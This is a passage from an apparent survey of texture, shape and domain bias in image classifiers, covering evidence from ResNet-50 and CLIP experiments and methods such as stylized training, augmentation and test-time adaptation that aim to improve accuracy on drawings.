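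The filter is strong enough to hurt networks that rely on texture. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, where many classes, such as farmland, are little more than a texture. Those networks lost a lot of accuracy when the same kind of filter reduced the texture. The smaller loss on everyday photographs is therefore some evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture less than the aerial and satellite networks do.

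Shuffling has a different problem. Besides removing shape, it adds a grid of sharp false edges, because the tiles don't match at their borders. The texture measure can't show this because Burgert and colleagues capped it at 100%. In a separate check, they copied only the borders of the shuffled tiles onto the original image. On an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with these lines alone and 7% with the tiles shuffled. The lines therefore account for about half of the loss, but they also interrupt some real contours, so this half isn't purely a reaction to false edges.

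Modern training might help with shuffled images because it often includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so the network has already learned from images with false borders. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the 8 × 8 grid the ResNet-50 with modern training did about as well as the standard one with the lines alone (55% against 54%), but much better with shuffled tiles (34% against 7%).

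The choice of images probably made texture look less important than it is. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked images that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. The task also had only 16 broad categories, and telling a dog from a truck doesn't take much surface detail. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. The 38% loss from reducing texture was nearly twice the loss on the easier images. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall.

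These results make it hard to argue that a standard ResNet-50 uses little besides texture. If it did, tiles 37 pixels wide should have contained most of the information it needed, apart from any disruption caused by the borders. But the results don't show that texture is unimportant, and the ranking of the two cues depends on methods that disturb one more than the other.

### Can the networks use the arrangement of parts?

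Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks use shape without removing texture from the images. They used an image generator to produce 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network can't distinguish them by the tiles' contents alone. The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

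ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right (16.7%). If its errors on the two pictures of a pair were independent, that would mean getting about 41% of single pictures right. The three BagNets each got between one and four pairs right, which suggests that the places where tiles meet don't reveal the answer. The best models came close to human performance. SigLIP, which was trained on images and text as CLIP was, scored 77.8%, while a vision transformer with similar ImageNet accuracy but trained on labels in the ordinary way scored 23.6%.

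In this study, training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. The correlation between the two measures across all 86 models was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. High shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts.

Domain bias may have lowered ResNet-50's score. Doshi and colleagues instructed the generator to produce paintings with a black paint texture on a grey background, which are unlike most ImageNet photographs, while SigLIP's web training images probably included many paintings. In a separate comparison that depends less on correct answers, even ResNet-50's last layer represented two pictures made of the same tiles as more alike than two pictures of the same animal made of different tiles. The later layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model,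 showed the opposite pattern.

This fits the results of Burgert and colleagues, whose standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when they rearranged large image tiles. Both studies indicate that the network depends mostly on regions smaller than the whole object. Neither shows how much of the useful information in those regions is surface texture and how much is contour.

Kim and colleagues tried to measure reliance on shape and texture separately with new images. They chose ten groups of ImageNet classes that people can recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people can recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For the shape groups, they drew the object's contours in white on black. For the texture groups, they rearranged patches from inside the object, which removed its outline. A network scored 1 if its first guess was correct, 1/2 if its second was, 1/3 if its third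 was, and so on.

ResNet-50 averaged nearly the same on contours (0.56) as on textures (0.57). The 9-pixel BagNet averaged 0.05 on contours and 0.72 on textures, as expected of a network that can't use large shapes. ResNet-50 can therefore recognise some objects from contours alone, but this doesn't establish that it gives both cues equal weight in a photograph, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose classes with distinctive contours or textures.

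They also dispute Burgert and colleagues' benchmark because it didn't show a greater preference for shape in networks whose training was meant to encourage it. This criticism is fair only if the training works as intended. Doshi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it does, at least for the arrangement of parts.

### What the dispute changes for drawings and stylized images

The four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested did worse on outlines than on silhouettes, and ResNet-50 also does badly on ImageNet-Sketch. This seems to favour the texture hypothesis, because outlines keep the contours and discard the texture, so networks that rely on local contours should cope fairly well with them. But a pen line also differs from the edge of an object in a photograph, where two surfaces of different brightness or colour meet. A network that had learned to use photographic edges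 might fail on pen lines, so here too the change of domain could explain the poor results.

A drop in accuracy on stylized images probably doesn't show whether a classifier relies on texture or on local contours, because stylization is likely to disrupt both. AdaIN alters every channel in the feature maps, and those channels respond to short edges and corners as well as to surface patterns. Stylizing a penguin therefore replaces its feathers with brushstrokes and is also likely to break up or redraw the small contours around its eye and beak.

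This is an inference from how AdaIN works, and the experiments described here didn't test it. Researchers could check it by applying Burgert and colleagues' edge measures to SIN images and their original photographs. If the inference is right, a large loss of accuracy on SIN shows that a network depends on local detail of some kind, but not that the detail is texture.

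## Does the bias come from the training images or from the network?

In experiments so far, the bias comes more from the training images than from the network. Convolutional networks can learn to classify by shape when their training requires it. CLIP, which classifies drawings well, loses more than half of its accuracy on them when researchers remove drawings from its training data.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture disagree, once with the shape as the correct answer and once with the texture. Some of the images were large letters (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture), such as an H made of little S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer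 images and less training time to do so.

The letters make a fair test because every image shows both letters completely. Hermann and colleagues ran the same comparison on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, but those results are harder to interpret because style transfer may have damaged one cue more than the other. Still, nothing in the design of these networks prevents them from using shape. Hermann and colleagues then looked for what in ordinary ImageNet training leads networks towards texture.

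### Augmentation, training task and architecture

Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, had the largest effect. Standard ImageNet training uses a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. A crop that small might show a penguin's feathers but none of its outline. When ResNet-50 was trained on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose and accuracy fell in three other networks.

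Hermann and colleagues also distorted the colours of training photographs, blurred them and added noise. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. All accuracies are top-1.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
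| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + more images altered | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + three times the training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Shape bias more than tripled, although the network was trained on no stylized images or drawings beyond the few in ImageNet. Accuracy on sketches improved much less, by 8.1 points, and colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of them. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points but did not improve accuracy on sketches. The accuracy gap between photographs and sketches shrank from 54.2 to 40.6 points, partly because accuracy on photographs fell.

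The training task mattered less. Hermann and colleagues tried four tasks that don't use class labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and then trained a classifier on the resulting features. The shape bias of ResNet-50 ranged from 14.4% to 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. The highest value came from SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to differently altered copies of one image. The alterations, which include colour distortion and blur, explain this score better than the task does, because a network trained with labels on the same alterations reached 40.4%.

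Architecture also affected shape bias, but less than augmentation did. With standard training, VGG16 had a shape bias of 11.2% and AlexNet 28.2%. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, lowered its shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the visual system of primates scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. No change of architecture raised shape bias above 50%, the point at which a network classifies by shape more often than by texture, while augmentation changed the shape bias of a single architecture by 42.7 points.

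Even networks that classify by texture encode much information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, where chance was 6.25%. With AlexNet's features, it identified shape in 77.9% and texture in 65.6%. Shape was harder to recover after these layers, so the networks seem to discard some shape information just before the output.

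The length of training can also affect the bias. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed one CLIP model through 65 passes over its training data. The model's preference for texture peaked early and then declined, although neither the data nor the architecture changed.

### What explains CLIP's accuracy on drawings?

CLIP differs from ImageNet-trained networks in several ways, so its better accuracy on drawings doesn't show which difference is responsible. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image to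 its own caption.

A network that does better on ImageNet usually does better on other test sets too, so Fang and colleagues compared networks by their effective robustness. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ImageNet-trained network's accuracy on a target domain $T$ from its accuracy on ImageNet, $S$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

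$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_T(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_S(f)\big).$$

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one set of networks on the photographs with these captions, as CLIP does, and another set with class labels. In both sets, accuracy on out-of-domain images rose with ImageNet accuracy along roughly the same trend, and neither set came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. However, the best caption-trained network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a difference on sketches would be hard to detect.

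A second experiment used about 15 million Flickr images from the YFCC collection. Training CLIP on this collection does make it more robust. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the other test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained with all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

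Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kind of images it was trained on. Changing the prompts improved effective robustness only by lowering accuracy on ImageNet, and contrastive training on ImageNet's own photographs gave little or no robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the same images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

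They attribute this to the greater diversity of web images, but they compared whole collections and didn't isolate what made one better than another. The choice of collection does make a difference. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six public sources of captioned images and found that the performance of models trained on each source varied substantially across test sets.

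### Duplicated images and familiar domains

Web training images could help CLIP classify a sketch of a penguin in two ways. The training data might contain that sketch or a near copy, which is called sample contamination, and the test would then partly measure memory. Or the data might contain other sketches, of penguins or other objects, so that the test image is new but its domain is familiar. This is called domain contamination, and removing duplicates from the training data does not eliminate it.

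In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined whether the bias comes from the training images. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and found near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION held nothing similar, and up to 69% when LAION held a duplicate.

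They then removed 8.3 million of about 200 million LAION images, every one that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training photograph did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so the model still had an effective robustness of roughly 31 points. Close copies of test images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

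Most drawings were still in the training data, though, because the filtering removed only those that resembled a test image. The researchers acknowledged this in 2023 and didn't try to remove the whole domain, because they saw no clear way to define its limits.

### Training CLIP without renditions

A year later Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew that boundary with their texture-based labelling rule and domain classifiers. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these and chose the best at detecting natural images and the best at detecting renditions. They counted an image as ambiguous if the two disagreed.

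The classifiers can run at a default setting or at a strict one, which has 98% precision on a validation set. The strict setting misses more than half of the natural images and renditions, so its figures are lower bounds. The table shows the make-up of ImageNet's training set and of LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M.

| | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, default | 89.20% | 9.62% | 1.18% |
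| ImageNet, strict | 36.00% | 63.60% | 0.40% |
| LAION-200M, default | 60.74% | 25.41% | 13.86% |
| LAION-200M, strict | 28.40% | 63.70% | 7.90% |

At the default setting, LAION-200M has about twelve times ImageNet's share of renditions. It is also much larger, so it holds nearly 28 million renditions, compared with about 15,000 in ImageNet. The set that the researchers cleaned of close copies in 2023 was still at least 6.4% renditions.

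Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict setting to extract 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, some with renditions and some without. The next table gives average top-1 accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions. The renditions come from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five parts of DomainNet, a 345-class collection that includes clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The cleaned test sets contain only images that passed the strict setting for their domain.

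| Training images | Natural | Renditions | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept only around 40% of its usual accuracy on most of the cleaned rendition test sets. That proportion hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs probably wouldn't solve the problem. Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on the cleaned renditions and barely affected accuracy on natural images.

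The loss was also specific to renditions, where the natural-only model's effective robustness fell most of the way back to that of ImageNet-trained networks. On new sets of photographs, the model had the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION images, so CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar photographs must come from something other than the renditions in its training data.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet. They trained some ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet photographs chosen by the natural-image classifier, and others on random ImageNet samples of similar size. The two groups did not perform significantly differently on any test set. The few renditions in ImageNet evidently don't help much, so ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch remain fair tests of an unfamiliar domain for networks trained only on ImageNet.

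### Mixing photographs and renditions

The researchers also varied the proportion of renditions while keeping the total number of images constant. The main text places the best mixture between one rendition for every three natural images and equal numbers of each, but a figure caption gives a range from equal numbers to three renditions for every natural image. Both ranges include equal numbers, but it is unclear whether using more or fewer renditions than that is better. These mixtures are best when both domains count, so someone who mainly needs to classify photographs might choose fewer renditions.

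In another experiment they added renditions to a fixed set of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. CLIP evidently learns some features from natural images that are useful for renditions, but it learns them much more efficiently from renditions themselves. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, though the benefit soon levelled off.

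### Photographs in the rendition test sets

Some of the test images were in the wrong domain too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each test set by hand. They found 22 natural images in the sample from ImageNet-R, 49 in ImageNet-Sketch, 101 in DomainNet's paintings and 134 in its infographics, but none among its doodles. At their default setting, the classifiers put the share of natural images in ImageNet-R at 9.8%, more than four times the 2.2% counted by hand. The claim that at least 5% of ImageNet-R belongs to the wrong domain therefore depends on the classifiers, and the true share may be lower.

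Cleaning the rendition sets lowered the natural-only model's score from 22.0% to 17.8% but barely changed the scores of the models trained with renditions. This would be expected if stray photographs had inflated the score of a model trained only on photographs.

But photographs probably account for only about one of those four points. According to the hand labels, they make up 5.4% of the seven rendition sets on average. If the natural-only model got roughly 40% of them right, about the same as for other photographs, and 18% of the remaining images, its overall score would be about 19%. Most of the drop probably comes from the other images that cleaning removed. The strict setting kept only 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R. The discarded images included many ambiguous pictures and less typical renditions, which may be easier for a model trained on photographs.

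### How far does the conclusion hold?

The natural-only model scored 17.8%, far above chance, which is at most 0.5% on these test sets, so some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings. The remaining loss is also partly due to the network, because one that generalised better from photographs wouldn't need so many drawings. These experiments show that renditions in the training data largely fix the problem for the one CLIP architecture tested, but another architecture might need fewer.

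Because the labelling rule is based on texture, a photograph too blurred to show surface detail counts as a rendition, while a realistic computer rendering counts as natural. LAION-Natural therefore lacks both drawings and many photographs from which a model might learn to recognize objects without texture. Either absence could explain the natural-only model's low score. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that the drawings matter more, since adding blur to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on sketches by only 0.9 points, but they used a different network and perhaps a milder blur.

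The two LAION subsets may also contain different objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't match the subsets' classes, so LAION-Rendition could help partly because it has more examples of the objects in the rendition tests. The ambiguous images probably help too. The random LAION sample did about as well on renditions as the 13-million-image mixture, although clear renditions made up only an estimated 8% to 14% of the sample, compared with 23% of the mixture.

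Later work mostly supports the conclusion and makes it more precise. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet, with training sets of comparable size. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5% on sketches. Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. The other kinds of picture therefore closed about two fifths of the gap, an effect that an experiment removing all renditions together couldn't have measured. However, the models failed on doodles even after training on all the other domains.

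Kempf and colleagues also found that training on a domain doesn't always help a model classify images from it. When they added sketches of some classes to the training photographs and tested the model on sketches of other classes, it scored 19.2%, no better than with photographs alone. The model may have learned that any sketch must belong to one of the classes it had seen sketched. When the added sketches showed objects that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 27.1%. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels also gained from a wider range of domains, as expected from Fang and colleagues' conclusion, but CLIP consistently outperformed them. The training method may therefore matter somewhat more than Fang and colleagues thought.

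*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports a related pattern in CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their accuracy fell more on datasets less like ImageNet, which the paper describes as consistent with domain contamination.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to web-trained models. Li and colleagues accept that the older test sets are no longer out-of-domain for these models, so they invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 broad categories, and the best models matched or beat the best people. The test images all began as photographs, so the results don't show that CLIP could recognise drawings without having seen any. They do suggest that some large models can cope with kinds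 of image that were rare or absent in their training data.

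## What restores accuracy on other visual domains?

Training methods that use only ImageNet photographs recover a small part of the lost accuracy. The best of the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper compared scored 46.8% on ImageNet-R, against 36.2% for the original network, a gain of about a fifth of the 56-point loss. Adding real drawings to the training data works much better, as it did for CLIP, but someone has to collect the drawings and know in advance which domains will matter. Most of the methods in this section try to improve accuracy without such drawings.

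### Training on stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues built SIN partly as a training set. When every photograph of a penguin has the texture of a different painting, texture no longer indicates the class, so the network has to use features that stylization preserves.

Besides training a network on SIN alone, they trained a ResNet-50 on SIN and ImageNet together, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The table combines their results on ImageNet and ImageNet-C with Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements of the same networks on other domains. The ImageNet-C column shows error as a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same corrupted photographs, so lower is better. The other columns show top-1 accuracy.

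| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | SIN, 16 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.7 | 36.2% | 24.1% | 37.1% |
| SIN | 60.18% | 77.3 | 40.2% | 30.1% | 90.9% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 74.59% | 69.3 | 41.6% | 29.7% | 91.0% |
| SIN and ImageNet, then ImageNet | 76.72% | 73.8 | 38.9% | 26.9% | 45.0% |

Joint training seems to offer the best tradeoff. It lowers accuracy on photographs by 1.5 points and raises it by more than five points on both renditions and sketches. Training on SIN alone lowers accuracy on photographs by 16 points and does no better on renditions.

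Fine-tuning on photographs restores ImageNet accuracy but undoes much of the gain on other domains. The network keeps about half of its gain on renditions and sketches, and only 15% of its gain on SIN. Its final score on photographs is 0.6 points above the original network's, which Geirhos and colleagues take as a sign that SIN is useful extra training data even for ordinary classification. However, the extra training may also have helped, since this network had 45 more passes through the combined data and another 60 through ImageNet. The comparison doesn't include a network with the same amount of additional training on photographs alone.

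The corruption results are uneven too. Training on SIN alone reduced the error on all three kinds of noise by eight to eleven points, but raised it from 74.7 to 88.8 on defocus blur and from 56.6 to 79.0 on brightness changes. Joint training reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions and raised it by about one point on each of the other two, zoom blur and brightness.

Other ways of altering the training photographs work better than SIN. The network that scored 46.8% on renditions also had the best score on sketches, 32.6%, and lost only 0.4 points on photographs. Its training combined DeepAugment and AugMix. DeepAugment randomly distorts the internal values of an image-processing network, then passes photographs through it, which produces strange colours and surfaces. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. NoisyMix, which combines image mixing with added noise, reached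 45.8% on renditions and 31.2% on sketches while raising ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points. Training can therefore improve accuracy on drawings without reducing it on photographs.

### Stylizing training images with one another

SIN needs a collection of nearly 80,000 paintings. Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, showed that the training images can supply the styles instead. Their method applies AdaIN at full strength to a random 10% of the images during training. A photograph of a horse might take on the look of a cartoon guitar but keep the label "horse".

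They tested this on PACS, again training each network on three of the four domains and testing it on the remaining one. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with three sources of style.

| Source of style | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate collection of paintings | 96.3% | 84.6% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| Other training domains | 96.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 84.6% |
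| The image's own domain | 96.5% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 83.5% |

The best rival method in the comparison averaged 81.8%. The paintings added almost nothing beyond what the other training domains supplied. Even giving photographs the style of other photographs, and sketches the style of other sketches, produced an average accuracy within about a point of that achieved with the paintings.

These comparisons are with rival methods, so they don't directly show how much stylization adds to ordinary training. Wang and colleagues' plain AlexNet provides a rough baseline. It scored 54% on sketches, while the AlexNet that Somavarapu and colleagues trained with styles from the other domains scored 71.2%. On photographs, the scores were 87.7% and 89.8%. The studies used different training settings, so stylization may not account for the whole difference.

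The benefit seems to depend on a change of style between training and testing. On VLCS, which consists of photographs from four collections, the method averaged 73.8% and the best competing method averaged 73.9%.

PACS is also an easier problem than generalizing from ImageNet alone. Networks tested on one kind of hand-made picture had already trained on the other two, and those tested on photographs had trained on all three. They had also started from ImageNet weights, so even the photographs were not a new domain. An ImageNet classifier's training set has almost no drawings to take styles from. The third row of the table is therefore the most relevant to it, but even there the networks trained on several domains.

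### Imitating the development of human sight

Babies first see the world blurred, with little contrast or colour. The "developmental visual diet" in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) imitates this by degrading a network's training images heavily at first, then improving them according to measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. It changes neither the architecture nor the labels, and the test images are always sharp.

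The first of the diet's three parts is blur. For an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 corresponds to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity of 20/20 corresponds to 0.3 pixels. Colour is the simplest part. Each training image mixes its greyscale and full-colour versions, and the share of colour grows with age.

Contrast takes more work. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of brightness to fine detail. The method deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold

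$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)},$$

where $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth and $\lambda$ controls how fast it falls. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 100. At birth, with $C_t = 0$, the network loses every pattern weaker than one ten-thousandth of the strongest. If $C_t$ has risen to 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold is 20 times lower.

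Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, using three versions of a visual diet that differ mainly in how quickly the network's simulated age increases during training. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger one raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest raised shape bias to 0.90, within the human range. These shape biases are medians over categories, so they aren't strictly comparable with those from other studies.

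Contrast had the largest effect. In a separate set of runs, developing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity alone and 0.85 for the full diet. Showing the same degradations in random order gave a lower shape bias.

The main experiments don't include ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or SIN, so the evidence on unfamiliar domains is indirect. The closest test is IllusionBench, which has 6,874 pictures of scenes arranged to form an object, such as a forest in the shape of a cat. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the strongest diet identified the hidden shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylized images. These pictures test whether a network can find a large shape among misleading details, whereas the difficulty with a pen drawing is that most of the detail is missing.

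The diet also improved accuracy on damaged photographs. When the damage was severe, accuracy was about twice that of the ordinary network for noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as high for faults such as heavy compression. The diet includes blur, but the network had no training on noise or weather effects.

### Guidance from language

An ordinary label identifies a class without showing how it relates to others. The usual training loss therefore penalizes a network equally for mistaking a king penguin for an albatross or for a lorry, if the probability of the correct class is the same. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to supply the missing relations.

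In the explicit form of their method, a frozen language model (one whose weights don't change during training) turns a short description of each class into a vector. For each batch of $N$ images, the method computes how similar every pair of images is according to the vision network, and how similar their class descriptions are. It then adds a penalty for disagreement to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2,$$

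where $S_v$ and $S_l$ are the tables of similarities for images and descriptions. If the descriptions of penguin and albatross have a similarity of 0.8 but the two images have a similarity of 0.3, that pair adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the sum. The language model has no role after training, so classifying an image costs nothing extra.

The implicit form uses a frozen block of a language model instead of an extra penalty. The block sits between the vision network and the final classifier, with small trainable layers on either side to match the dimensions.

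Gowda and colleagues trained networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images, and then tested them on ImageNet-R:

| Training | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 58.7% | 10.6% |
| Explicit guidance | 65.6% | 15.0% |
| Implicit guidance | 60.0% | 12.1% |

Explicit guidance raised accuracy by 4.4 points on renditions and 6.9 on photographs. It mostly improved the classifier in general, and the gap between the two scores grew slightly. Implicit guidance helped less here and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, from 77.0% to 74.1%.

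Language may not account for all of the explicit method's gains. Images of the same class share one description, so their target similarity is 1, and the penalty pulls them together whatever the description contains. Replacing each description with an arbitrary vector would show how much the meaning of the words contributes. The scores on renditions are also so low that it is hard to predict how the method would affect a full ImageNet classifier.

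### Adapting to the test images

The methods described so far change how a network learns. Test-time adaptation instead uses unlabelled test images to adjust a trained model or its predictions. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares 23 such methods and groups them by what they update.

Some methods update a few of the model's parameters. TPT, for example, makes many altered copies of a test image and keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently. It averages the predictions for these copies and adjusts the text prompt to reduce the entropy of the average,

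$$H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$. Entropy is high when the model is undecided. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. TPT then classifies the image with the adjusted prompt and resets it before the next one. TPS works in a similar way but shifts the vectors that represent the classes.

Other methods don't change the model's parameters but keep a record of earlier test images. ECALP links images with similar features and spreads labels among them, and OnZeta uses past predictions to estimate how common each class is. BCA also updates its class estimates as test images arrive. A few methods change only the current prediction. ZERO, for instance, takes a vote among the model's confident predictions on copies of the image.

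The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from CLIP without adaptation.

| Method | What it updates | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | Text prompt | +2.1 | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| TPS | Class vectors | +3.6 | +5.3 | +4.2 |
| ECALP | Record of test images | +3.5 | +3.7 | +5.7 |
| OnZeta | Record of test images | +4.4 | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| BCA | Record of test images | +1.4 | +1.3 | −10.3 |
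| ZERO | Prediction only | +2.2 | +2.7 | +1.6 |

Of the 23 methods, 21 improved accuracy on ImageNet-R and 19 on ImageNet-Sketch. Most also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they hardly reduced domain bias. CLIP's accuracy gap between photographs and sketches was 20.6 points without adaptation, 20.0 with TPS and 19.1 with OnZeta. OnZeta may have benefited somewhat from the test sets, because it estimates class frequencies and both ImageNet's validation set and ImageNet-Sketch have 50 images per class.

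Updating parameters at test time slows classification. TPT took 0.35 seconds per image, while most methods that don't update parameters took between 0.10 and 0.15. Carrying updates over from one image to the next can also let mistakes accumulate. When TPT was no longer reset after each image, its accuracy eventually fell to about 3%.

All of these results are for CLIP, which was trained on millions of drawings. Adaptation may be helping CLIP use what it already learned about sketches, and a network trained only on photographs has learned much less about them.

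### Does greater shape bias explain the gains?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that relying on shape makes a network more accurate, at least on distorted photographs, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and the network then did better on most of the distortions in their tests.

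The networks had the same architecture and different training images, but training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) changes more than shape bias. It also exposes the network to a much wider range of colours and surfaces, which could improve robustness on its own.

The results on ImageNet-C only partly fit the argument. The network trained on SIN alone had a slightly higher error than the ordinary one, despite its very high shape bias. But it also started from a much lower accuracy on clean photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper found that it kept 66% of its ImageNet accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 54% for the ordinary network.

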